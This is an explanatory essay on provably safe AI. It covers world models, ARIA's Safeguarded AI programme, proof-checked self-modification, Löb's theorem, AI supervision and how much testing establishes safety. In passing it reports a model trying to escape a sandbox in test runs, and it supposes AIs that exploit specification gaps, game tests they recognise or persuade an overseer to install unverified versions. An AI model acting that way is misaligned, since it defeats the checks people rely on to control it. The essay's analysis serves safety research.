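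A definition of harm also needs a baseline, because a patient may die even after the best possible treatment. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a research programme at ARIA, says one option is a specification that could limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This is an improvement, but the verifier then has to model two futures, only one of which will happen.

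Researchers have also tried to learn specifications from human behaviour. Suppose Ana loses a game of chess. She may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Dalrymple and colleagues report that most sources of data leave this kind of ambiguity, even with infinite data. To choose between the explanations, a learning program needs an assumption about how people make mistakes, and a slightly wrong assumption can lead it to very different conclusions.

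### People in the model

Ana sometimes opens the greenhouse door, which cools the air faster. Her model gives a range for each minute that is wide enough to include the minutes when the door is open, but it doesn't predict when she will open it or how likely she is to do so. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. The model contains a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for all of them.

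Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using nondeterminism to model people. They doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and they note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. With a nondeterministic model, engineers only have to list the things people might do, without predicting which of them they will do.

A longer list makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to obtain. Suppose Ana adds the possibility that she leaves the door open on a frosty night, when the temperature could fall by a degree a minute even with the heater on. Then no controller can guarantee that the seedlings survive. She would need a stronger heater, or a spring that closes the door.

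An AI that sends messages has no equivalent of the spring. If the model assumes that readers might do anything after reading a message, the verifier must allow for the worst thing they could do and reject even "Good morning". If the model leaves out the possibility that a reader sends her savings to a fraudster, the verifier may pass a message that persuades her to do it. A useful model would have to describe which messages lead people to do what, and a superintelligence might understand that far better than the people who wrote the model.

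### When the model is occasionally wrong

Engineers can allow for a model that is sometimes wrong if they know how often it is wrong. Suppose a verifier has proved that the system stays safe for n steps in the model, and the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most e, whatever has happened before. The model is then right at all n steps with a probability of at least (1 − e)^n. The proof applies if the model is right throughout, so Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the system stays safe in the real world with at least that probability.

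| Chance of an error at each step | Guarantee over 1,000 steps | Guarantee over 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | Practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 36.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

If the chance of an error at each step is one in a million, the guarantee is excellent over a thousand steps but poor over a million. The greenhouse controller acts once a minute, so it would take almost two years to reach a million steps. A system that acts a thousand times a second would reach that number in about 17 minutes.

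These figures are minimums, because an error in the model doesn't always cause harm. If a draught cools the greenhouse by 0.5 degrees in one minute instead of the predicted 0.4, the seedlings will be fine.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. This makes each proof easier, but it doesn't by itself raise the overall chance of safety. If each of a thousand approval periods has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying safe, the chance over all million steps is the same 36.8 per cent. Operators gain more if they use the pauses to correct the model. They can also run a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system when the two disagree. The backup is necessary because switching off a controller can be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car. A monitor can catch a slow drift,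 such as a heater that gradually weakens, but it may be too late if the first visible error is the disaster.

The formula also requires a limit on e that holds whatever the AI does. Ana could estimate e from last year's temperatures, but those resulted from last year's decisions. An AI that looks for unusual plans will create situations that nobody has measured. If the model wrongly predicts a good result in some of those situations, the AI has a reason to choose them, and the model's errors then become much more frequent than Ana estimated.

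### Can anyone model the dangers that matter?

Critics of guaranteed safety have raised five practical objections. They concern the gap between proofs and physical things, the complexity of the worst threats, missing data, the timing of help from AI, and the difficulty of knowing which machine a proof describes.

The landing of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 illustrates the gap between a proof and a physical outcome. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used a verification tool called PropCheck to make sure that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or that a transistor would not burn out on the way. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 per cent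 to about 40. The critics conclude, much as Fetzer did, that people can prove things only about symbols, and that any guarantee about the world will be a rough estimate that holds for a short period. They add that no self-driving car comes with a proof that it will never crash, although such a proof would be extremely valuable.

Supporters reply that physicists already know the relevant laws. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the best current theories appear to be completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification could require the system to stay within those domains. They may be right about the laws, but engineers can't calculate much directly from them. Engineers use different simplifications for optical fibres and for friction, and choose them by experiment. Someone who knew only quantum theory couldn't work out all the forms that ice takes under pressure. Supporters have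 a better answer about the missing proofs for cars, which is that AI may soon let people produce such proofs with far less effort.

DNA synthesis is the critics' main example of a threat that is too complex to model. A sequence could do harm as the genome of a new virus, or if someone inserted it into a human cell. The critics argue that a computer would have to simulate a new virus inside a human body for years to predict its effects precisely. In 2022, researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating a whole body for a year would take about 10^18 times as much work, even if human cells were equally simple.

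Some proposals are narrow enough not to need such a simulation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Its specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, and proving that the machine refuses everything on the list is ordinary software verification. But the same paper also describes an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit, and the objection applies fully to that AI. The difference between the two systems matters most with a superintelligence, which might design a dangerous virus that resembles nothing on the list.

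The same problem arises in software. Suppose an AI writes a program that sends ordinary requests to an old database on the internet, and one unusual series of them triggers an undiscovered fault. To prove that the program will never trigger such a fault, a verifier would need an exact description of every machine the program might contact. Proving that Ana's own database can handle any series of requests is much easier, because she has its code. Some supporters therefore want to use proofs mainly to protect infrastructure from hostile AI, rather than to prove that an AI is harmless. This would block many attacks, but not one by an AI that secretly built its own equipment.

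Even a perfect model needs data about the present state of the world. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes. But Dalrymple and colleagues don't require a complete model, only enough detail for the specification. Ana needs one thermometer reading, not the position of every air molecule. Whether this answers the objection depends on the threat. Small differences in the air hardly affect the seedlings, but a small difference in a virus or an immune system can decide whether a patient lives.

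People might ask AI to write the models and collect the data, but the critics doubt that this help would come in time. Human experts have spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping and are still far from what the proofs would need, so an AI that only matched those experts might not be enough. A superintelligence might be enough, but people would need the guarantee before building it. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to avoid this problem with a specialised AI that works only with a proof checker and learns little beyond mathematics and computer science. They also expect AI to propose specifications and find cases where two of them differ.

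Later events support their view about proofs, because AI agents helped to verify a small operating system in 2026, before anyone had built a superintelligence. The evidence about models is mixed. Ebner's agents made a mistake in modelling a processor, even though processors come with manuals, but a different AI soon found it.

The last objection is that a buyer with a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser still has to know that the proof describes the machine on her bench. The machine might contain a faulty chip or a secret back door. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't see the computer it runs on. The critics expect such proofs to require continuous physical inspection with full access to hardware and code, which AI companies are unlikely to allow. Dalrymple and colleagues compare their certificates to the checks that made nuclear treaties possible, but those treaties also relied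 heavily on inspectors. Tegmark and Omohundro's tamper-detecting hardware might help if someone can build it. Ammann counts matching the proof to the machine among the problems that still need work, and suggests starting from existing research on supply-chain security and on proofs that reveal no private information.

### Assumptions that every method makes

Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model, arguing that every way of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. For example, a company that relies on testing assumes that its tests resemble real use. A world model puts such assumptions in writing, so regulators and the public can challenge them.

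This is a good reason to write assumptions down rather than leave them hidden, but writing them down doesn't make them true. Some methods need fewer assumptions than others. Ana's spending limit depends on her software, her hardware and there being no other route to her bank. A proof that nobody comes to harm depends on all of those and on a model of human beings.

They also argue that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would be impossible in a world that nobody could model. They conclude that if the danger is real, good enough models must be possible. But an attacker only has to predict how its chosen plan will turn out, while a verifier needs a model that is accurate for every plan it approves, including plans that the AI chose because the model is wrong about them. The attacker's knowledge might also exist only in its weights, where people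 couldn't read it.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used tool for testing Python programs, thinks that under this framework developers would have to show that the world model matches the world instead of showing that the AI is safe, and he sees no reason to think this is easier. He would rather they listed the threats that worry them and asked directly why each one would or wouldn't happen. He is especially dismissive of proofs that a DNA sequence is safe for humans, which he says would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He also thinks the weights of even a small language model are far too large for today's verifiers.

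He is right that a proof can't show whether its own model is accurate, but moving the problem can still help. Ana's failed proof about negative payments showed her a gap that she might not have put on a list of threats. A proof is good for finding such gaps in reasoning, but it can't reveal the hailstorm missing from her model. To find that, she would need something like the exercise Hatfield-Dodds recommends.

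### Specifications and a stronger search

People can't measure harm directly, so they often measure something related to it, such as the number of hospital admissions. Normally, admissions rise and fall with illness. But an AI told to keep admissions low could raise the price of an ambulance, and admissions would fall while more people died at home. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

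A flaw of this kind becomes more dangerous as the AI gets better at searching, even if the specification stays the same. Suppose one in a million of the business plans that an AI's specification accepts is harmful. An AI that takes the first accepted plan it finds will choose a harmful one about one time in a million. A more capable AI compares ten million accepted plans, about ten of them harmful, and picks the most profitable. If those ten earn the most because they avoid a cost that the specification overlooked, such as the safe disposal of waste, the AI will pick one of them every time.

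Dalrymple and colleagues therefore exclude goals without a limit, such as "the fewer admissions the better". If the rule is "at most 100 admissions a day", the AI gains nothing by going below 100, so it has less reason to distort the measure. But this doesn't help the business. Its AI already treats the specification as a limit and pursues profit within it, so it still finds the harmful plans that the limit wrongly allows.

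Engineers can also make the specification stricter than necessary. One proposal is to require that the AI has no incentive to influence the outside world. Like a sound verifier that refuses too much, such a specification rules out many harmless and useful plans. Engineers also have to define "influence" without leaving a similar gap. Years of success with weaker systems are poor evidence that a specification will work with a superintelligence, because the weaker systems may never have searched far enough to find the gap.

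### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to test these ideas in practice. Work began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. According to Ammann, the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through outputs that have been verified.

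ARIA has since changed the programme's method and aim. In November 2025, it cancelled a planned competition to fund specialised AI. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the competition to mathematical tools.

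The Safeguarded AI programme then dropped the next round of projects on physical systems, such as energy grids, and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the programme had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Events had disproved this, so demonstrating that a gate is safer than open access would have less effect. By May 2026, Ammann had taken over as director and considered international agreement on such a gate less likely in the near future. The programme's new aim was to make society more resilient.

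Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for internet connections between parts of a power grid, water system or air traffic control network. This avoids much of the difficulty with world models, because a firewall's specification concerns which data pass through it, and nobody has to model biology or human behaviour to prove it correct. An earlier American military research programme called HACMS also showed that the approach can work. Verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, one of them a crewed helicopter.

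The programme has published less evidence about outcomes in the physical world. ARIA highlights SAILS, a project that studies the supply of medicines. Its researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses for AI. They are still working with companies to build and test the systems, so the project hasn't yet shown that a guarantee about deliveries holds in practice.

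Much of the remaining research concerns world models and the certificates that a verifier can check against them. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes work at Oxford on certifying AI agents and at Birmingham on a type of certificate that limits the probability of failure. A simple certificate is a number that must keep falling until the system is safe. In Ana's greenhouse, the number is how far the temperature is below 18 degrees, the point where the AI takes over. If the greenhouse starts at 10 degrees and the heater reduces the gap by at least 0.1 degrees a minute, it reaches 18 degrees within 80 minutes. For a power grid, nobody could find such a number by hand. Ammann hopes that AI can learn one and that a small, trusted program can check it. As such methods improve, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine carefully.

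Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't think it can replace research on the safety of AI itself. Machine learning will outperform explicit software at some tasks, so people will keep using it for them. He also notes that a tool that only suggests actions becomes an agent once someone adds a short loop to carry them out.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also supports the move towards narrow specifications. It lists guaranteed safety by design as a research topic, but notes that verifiable models of an AI's effects are still hard to build. It also proposes turning part of what an AI has learned into verified code, but says this will work for only some knowledge. For example, a physicist can write a program that steers a rocket, but not one that recognises her mother the way she does.

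For AI agents with a specific job, such as customer service, the main problem may be that nobody has written down the safety rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports that most tests of agents include no safety requirement that software could verify. In the tests that do, simple fixed rules can enforce many of the requirements without making the agent less useful, but the rest still depend on an AI model's judgement.

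## Keeping a guarantee when the system changes itself

Ana's ten-line program provably stays in her notes folder, but the proof wouldn't cover a new version if the program could download one. A superintelligence might rewrite its code, retrain itself or build a successor, perhaps many times a day. Some companies are already trying to build software that improves itself, and Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reported that investors were being asked for hundreds of millions. The builders of such a system need a guarantee that covers versions nobody has written yet, and one way to get it is to restrict how the system may change.

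### Changing only with a proof

Suppose Ana adds a gate, a small piece of code that is the only way to install a new version of her program. Anyone may propose a version, including the program itself, but the proposal must come with a proof. The gate checks the proof and installs the version only if the proof establishes two things:

- While the new version runs, it writes only to the notes folder.
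- The new version leaves this gate, unchanged, as the only way to replace it.

Ana herself proves both properties for the first version. Because that version can be replaced only through the gate, the second version must also have them, and so must the third. By induction, every later version stays in the folder. This is the same kind of argument as the one about Ana's limit of 100 notes, except that each step now replaces the whole program.

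| Proposed version | Does it stay in the folder? | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a greeting, with a proof | Yes | Installs it |
| Drops the check for slashes | No | Refuses, because no valid proof exists |
| Keeps the check, but installs any later version without a proof | Yes, until someone replaces it | Refuses, because it breaks the second condition |
| Drops the check if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture | Probably | Refuses, because nobody has a proof |

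The last row shows the gate's main drawback, which is that it blocks harmless and even excellent changes if nobody can prove they are safe. For a large neural network, that would currently include almost every improvement. The old version can keep working in the meantime, so Ana still has the service, but a delay could be dangerous if the blocked change fixes a security flaw.

The gate also preserves any mistake in the property. If Ana moves her notes to another folder, the gate will refuse every version that writes there. She could keep the power to replace the gate by hand, but then an AI that can persuade her can get any version installed. The second condition also doesn't cover a separate successor. A program could save the successor's code among Ana's notes and persuade her to run it. For an AI, the rule would have to cover every system it builds or starts, as well as changes to itself.

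### The Gödel machine

The original design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. The proofs rely on axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, what its builders know about the environment, and a utility function, which measures how well the machine does over its lifetime. The second program searches until it proves that installing a rewrite of the code now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then installs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software.

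If the machine keeps its current code, the searcher can continue, so the proof has to show that the rewrite is better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine accepts is the best available in this sense, provided that the axioms are consistent. But the axioms also have to be true. Ana's greenhouse model is consistent but leaves out hail, so a machine that relied on it could prove that a fatal rewrite was an improvement.

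*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a related objection. The machine must assume in advance how likely different environments are, so its proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical estimates. The objection is right about those proofs, but a proof that a program rejects slashes doesn't depend on such probabilities.

A Gödel machine also doesn't preserve safety unless its utility function requires it. Suppose the function counts only the notes Ana's program saves per second. Checking for slashes takes time, so the machine might prove that removing the check is an improvement. It might even remove the requirement for proofs, since Schmidhuber's later survey *2006* (2007) allows for rewrites that destroy the proof searcher. Builders who want a lasting guarantee would have to add conditions like Ana's.

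A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much without a proof either, but engineers regularly improve software by testing it. His search method is also far too slow, because it is optimal only up to a constant factor that can be enormous. If the program that finds the proof is 20 instructions long, and each is one of 10 possible instructions, the factor is about 10^20. A search that should take a thousand steps could then take 10^23, or about three million years at a billion steps per second. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that rewrites its own code, tests its changes instead of proving that they are useful.

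### Löb's theorem

A system that judges a successor by its results faces another difficulty if the successor will also rely on proofs. Let T be a consistent set of axioms and rules, strong enough for arithmetic. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, concerns what T can prove about its own proofs:

**If T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S.**

So unless T can already prove S, it can't prove that its proofs of S would be trustworthy. For example, since T is consistent, it can't prove that 0 = 1, so it also can't prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". That statement is equivalent to "T is consistent", so Gödel's result about consistency follows from Löb's.

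The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. In T, L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S".

1. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L. Together these give S. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
2. By assumption, T proves "if T proves S, then S". Combining the two, T proves "if T proves L, then S".
3. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
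4. T therefore also proves that it proves L, and with step 2 this gives S.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modifying AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They call an agent "tiling" if it approves successors like itself, as one tile repeats across a floor. Suppose an agent, M1, takes an action only when it has a proof in T that the action keeps Ana's diary safe. M1 could build a faster agent, M2, which follows the same rule, but building M2 is itself an action, so M1 needs a proof that it is safe. M1 might reason like this:

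1. M2 acts only when it has a proof in T that the action keeps the diary safe.
2. So for every action M2 takes, T proves that the diary stays safe.
3. So the diary does stay safe.

M1 can establish the first two steps by reading M2's code. The third step requires M1 to prove in T that whatever T proves about the diary is true, and Löb's theorem rules this out for any statement that T can't already prove. Checking M2's actions one at a time would require M1 to work out all of M2's decisions in advance, so there would be no point in building M2. M1 therefore will not build a successor exactly as trustworthy as itself.

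Ana's gate avoids the problem because it requires only a proof that the new version follows the rule. Ana takes the third step herself, outside the system. To do so, she needs to believe that T proves only true statements, but she already relied on that when she installed the gate. The system can adopt a faster proof checker if it proves that the new checker accepts nothing the old one would refuse. But it can't adopt stronger axioms, so it may have to refuse some changes forever.

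### Other ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also consider giving each successor a weaker set of axioms. Suppose T1 consists of T0 and the assumption that T0 is sound, T2 adds the assumption that T1 is sound, and so on. An agent that uses T5 can approve a successor that uses T4, because T5 includes the assumption that T4 is sound. But after five replacements the agent uses T0, and it can't approve a successor that also uses T0. Starting with T1000 allows a thousand replacements, but each agent can still prove less than the one before.

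*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act. In a self-modifying system, this could mean allowing the machine to rewrite only certain parts of its code. The builders can then keep the part that acts fixed, but the machine can never improve that part.

Some agents can avoid the obstacle and approve similar successors if they can prove certain convenient facts about their environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that this works in environments described by a particular kind of causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. Builders would still have to show that the real world has the required structure.

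Another approach changes the logic. Many models of rational agents use standard logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences like L, and offers two alternatives that avoid the contradiction. These alternatives describe what an agent knows and believes, so builders would still need to connect them to proofs about a successor's code.

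An agent that works with probabilities may not meet the obstacle, because Löb's theorem concerns proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, say that an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version. They look for conditions under which an agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility never prefers to modify itself.

Trust can fail even when an agent's goals stay the same. In one example, an agent must press a red or a green button, then forgets its choice and chooses again. It knows that it will get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it considers one choice at a time and expects to press red the other time, it will press red. It would do better to rewrite itself as an agent that plans both choices together.

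Demski and colleagues prove that their agents don't prefer to modify themselves if such coordination problems are absent and several other conditions hold. One condition is that each modification changes the response to only a single observation, whereas a training update may change almost every response. Another is that the agent knows how good its future choice will be before it knows what it will choose, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relax this condition by allowing an error in the estimate. An agent might then prefer to modify itself, but its expected gain could not exceed the error.

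Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches, and they describe the most realistic version they hope for as "woefully unrealistic". Their theorems also cover only what the agent prefers, so an agent that does not want to drop a safeguard could still delete it by mistake while rewriting its code.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the obstacle as given and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. This may be the best that builders can do for some systems, but the risk accumulates with every change.

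### No algorithm can judge every change

Gumbau Mezquita argues that the problem is more general than any one proof system. He describes self-modification as a procedure that takes a program and returns a changed one. The change preserves a property if the program has it both before and after, or neither before nor after. He proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change preserves the property, provided that two conditions hold. The change must depend only on what the program does, not on how its code is written, and it must break the property in some programs but not create it in a program that never returns anything. Whether the change preserves the property is then itself a non-trivial semantic property of the original program, so Rice's theorem applies.

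His example shows that this may have little bearing on a program already known to be safe. The property is that a program answers every input, and the change removes every answer except the one for zero. No program has the property after this change, so the only hard question is which programs had it before. He infers from the theorem that even if a program is known to have the property, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will, but in this example an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct.

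The conclusion does hold for other changes. Suppose a program prints a stored text, and an update makes it run the text as code instead. The original program is harmless whatever the text contains, but the updated one will overwrite Ana's diary if the stored code does that. No algorithm can decide whether this will happen for every possible text. So no general test can determine whether a change keeps a program safe, even for programs that start out safe.

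Ana's gate doesn't need such a test, because it can refuse any update without a proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem doesn't apply if the system may make only a small, fixed set of changes that can't break the property. He also considers requiring a proof before each change, but objects that the repeated checks aren't guaranteed to be correct in general. He confuses finding proofs, which no algorithm can do for every safe change, with checking them, which one small program can do for every version.

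He concludes that permanent certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing. A simple update procedure is a counterexample:

```
def update(program):
    if program.version % 2 == 1:
        remove_slash_check(program)
    program.version = program.version + 2
```

The procedure removes the check from any program with an odd version number, so it breaks the property in some programs. Ana's program starts at version 2 and displays its version number on startup. Each update adds two to that number, which changes the program but keeps the number even, so the program never loses the check. The theorem rules out an algorithm that works for all starting programs, but Ana needs a proof only for hers.

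Gumbau Mezquita also warns of a period when a new version is already acting but nobody has finished checking it. He is right that this period is unavoidable if the system doesn't wait. A gate removes it by keeping the old version in place until the check is complete. This delays each new version, so developers racing to improve their systems will be tempted to skip the gate.

### One AI supervising another

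Gumbau Mezquita argues that if a simple checker can't judge a general AI, having a second AI supervise it and a third supervise the second only repeats the problem. A supervisor weaker than the AI would miss some violations. One strong enough to assess everything the AI does would itself be a general AI, and if it can also modify itself, his theorem applies to it too. However many supervisors the developers add, nobody has certified the one at the top. He directs this argument at scalable oversight, methods that help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge.

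A proof checker doesn't have to work out for itself whether the AI is safe, as the argument assumes a supervisor must, because the AI has to supply the proof. The Metamath checker is about 300 lines of Python and can check a proof by a superintelligence as reliably as one by a student. It never modifies itself, so the chain of supervisors can end there, with people who have read its code. They still have to trust the axioms, the specification and the hardware, as they did for the proof about Ana's ten lines.

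His argument is much stronger where there is no precise specification. Nobody can write a proof that a plan for a company is honest and wise, so a supervisor would have to judge the plan directly. A weak supervisor might be fooled, and a strong one would need its own supervisor. Debate and similar methods may still catch many mistakes, but they provide evidence about a supervisor's reliability, not proof that it will stay reliable.

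### Systems that keep learning

Even if an AI never rewrites its code, each training update invalidates any proof about its weights. Verifying every version would be slow even for small networks. Checking a single property after each of a million updates could take more than three and a half years at the 2026 competition's limit of 116 seconds for one question about ACAS Xu. Builders can skip most of these checks if they verify only the versions they put into use, but if an AI acts while it learns, every version is in use.

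A proof can sometimes cover a whole range of weights. In the network that compares two thermometers, every weight is 1 or −1, the output is at most 1, and the specification allows up to 1.5. If training can move each weight by up to 0.2, the output is still largest when one reading is 1 and the other is 0. One unit then produces at most 1.2 and the other produces zero, so the output is at most 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. A gate could therefore accept, without a new proof, any update that keeps every weight within 0.2 of its original value.

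The gate has to measure the total change since the proof. If it only limited each update to 0.01, a hundred updates could move a weight by 1. The limit also stops the network from learning anything that requires a larger change, and for a large language model the bounds would probably be too loose to permit any useful training.

Most developers test each new version instead. Gumbau Mezquita shows how this can fail with a sequence of programs in which version 1 handles only inputs 0 and 1 correctly, version 2 handles only inputs 0 to 2, and so on. If the testers also add one input each time, every version passes all its tests despite being faulty. He doesn't claim that this is likely to happen by accident, but an AI that knew the tests could arrange it deliberately. He goes too far when he says that any verifier that finishes can check only a limited part of a program's behaviour. Ana's proof,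 for example, covers every possible file name because it is based on the code.

A verified containment layer avoids most of these difficulties, because its proof doesn't depend on the AI behind it. Ana's spending limit would still hold even if her agent retrained every hour. But if the agent can change the layer, the layer needs a gate of its own.

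## How much evidence would make a design safe enough

Ana can't be certain that her diary is safe, because every proof about her program depends on a trusted base that might contain a mistake. Engineers who build aircraft and reactors can't be certain either, so they decide how much risk is acceptable, then collect evidence until they can argue that their design stays below that level. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), "safe enough" means that a system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. Builders of a superintelligence would therefore need to know how much risk is acceptable and what evidence could show that their design stays within that limit.

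### How engineers set a tolerable risk

A small harm can be acceptable at a frequency that would be intolerable for a disaster, so regulators set a separate limit for each severity. Dalrymple and colleagues call the resulting set of limits a societal risk curve. The rules for large passenger aircraft set these limits for each way an aircraft's systems can fail:

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable frequency |
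|---|---|
| Slightly smaller safety margin | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Much smaller safety margin, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Death or serious injury of a few people on board | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours |

Regulators derived the last figure from experience. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that these failures should be no more common in new designs, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this kind and gave each one a hundredth of the allowance. The hundred was a convenient guess, but regulators have since been able to check the result against accident records.

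AI developers have started to define severities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A risk curve also needs a frequency for each severity. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examined mainly the first version of Anthropic's safety framework and criticised the lack of rigorous justification for specific numerical thresholds. She also pointed out that several models together, or a long chain of indirect causes, could produce a catastrophe. This makes it hard to say how often a single system would cause one.

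### A harm that happens once and affects everyone

The aviation method works because people are still alive after an accident to count it and improve the next design. There is no record of how often a superintelligence kills everyone, and if one did, nobody would be left to correct the estimate.

Extending an existing risk curve doesn't solve this. Suppose a country accepts an accident that kills 100 people once in a thousand years, an average of 0.1 deaths a year. If it accepts the same average for an accident that kills all eight billion people, the limit is once in 80 billion years. But many people consider one large accident worse than many small ones with the same total deaths, so Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants tighten the limit with the square of the number of deaths, which makes it about once in 6 × 10^18 years. Either rule is defensible for a chemical plant, but for an accident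 that kills everyone they differ by a factor of 80 million, and no one could learn from experience which is right.

Neither rule counts the people who would never be born. Unlike passengers, who can refuse to fly, most of the people at risk from a superintelligence would also have no say in whether someone switches it on. But a superintelligence might prevent many deaths from disease, and refusing all risk would mean forgoing that chance. People can reasonably disagree about the limit, but even one in a billion, which is looser than either calculation suggests, is very hard to demonstrate by testing.

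### How much testing would be enough

Suppose a system does harm with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without harm is (1 − p)^n. This is about 5 per cent if p is 3/n, and lower if p is higher. A tester who sees no harm in n trials can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at one trial a second |
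|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| Above 1 in a million | 3 million | About 35 days |
| Above 1 in a billion | 3 billion | About 95 years |

One failure during testing would raise the last requirement to about 4.7 billion trials. If each trial is an hour of operation, 3 billion trials would take about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once. A large AI company could run 3 billion short conversations much faster, but something would have to judge every answer correctly, and short conversations are weak evidence of what an agent would do over a month. Even if Anthropic had found no problems in its 141,006 evaluation runs, it could have claimed only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 47,000.

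Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The test is only weak evidence for this, because a car that fails once in a million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing it. At 95 per cent confidence, the test shows only that the rate is at most three failures per million miles.

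Two papers from 1993 made the general case against relying on tests to confirm such low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testers could never run software for long enough. Engineers can write several versions of a program, but multiplying the versions' failure rates gives the combined rate only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli showed that confirming independence would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

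Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini calculated in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* how likely a system with no failures so far is to keep working. If a tester starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After a thousand failure-free hours, the chance of another thousand is one half. To be 99.9 per cent sure of the next thousand hours, the tester first needs 999,000 failure-free hours. Anyone who claims much more than this after a short test must have had good reasons for confidence before the test began, and those reasons have to come from the design.

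Current AI systems are far from one in a billion. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 per cent of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. That is 15 million times one in a billion. Ordinary use may be safer than a test that gives a model reasons to misbehave, but the gap is still very large.

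### When a system recognises the test

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the self-driving car's record could become misleading if people began to drive more aggressively around such cars. They advise developers of powerful AI to assume that conditions will change, because the AI itself will create new situations.

A system that recognises tests breaks the assumption more directly. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More tests of the same kind would have produced more misleading results.

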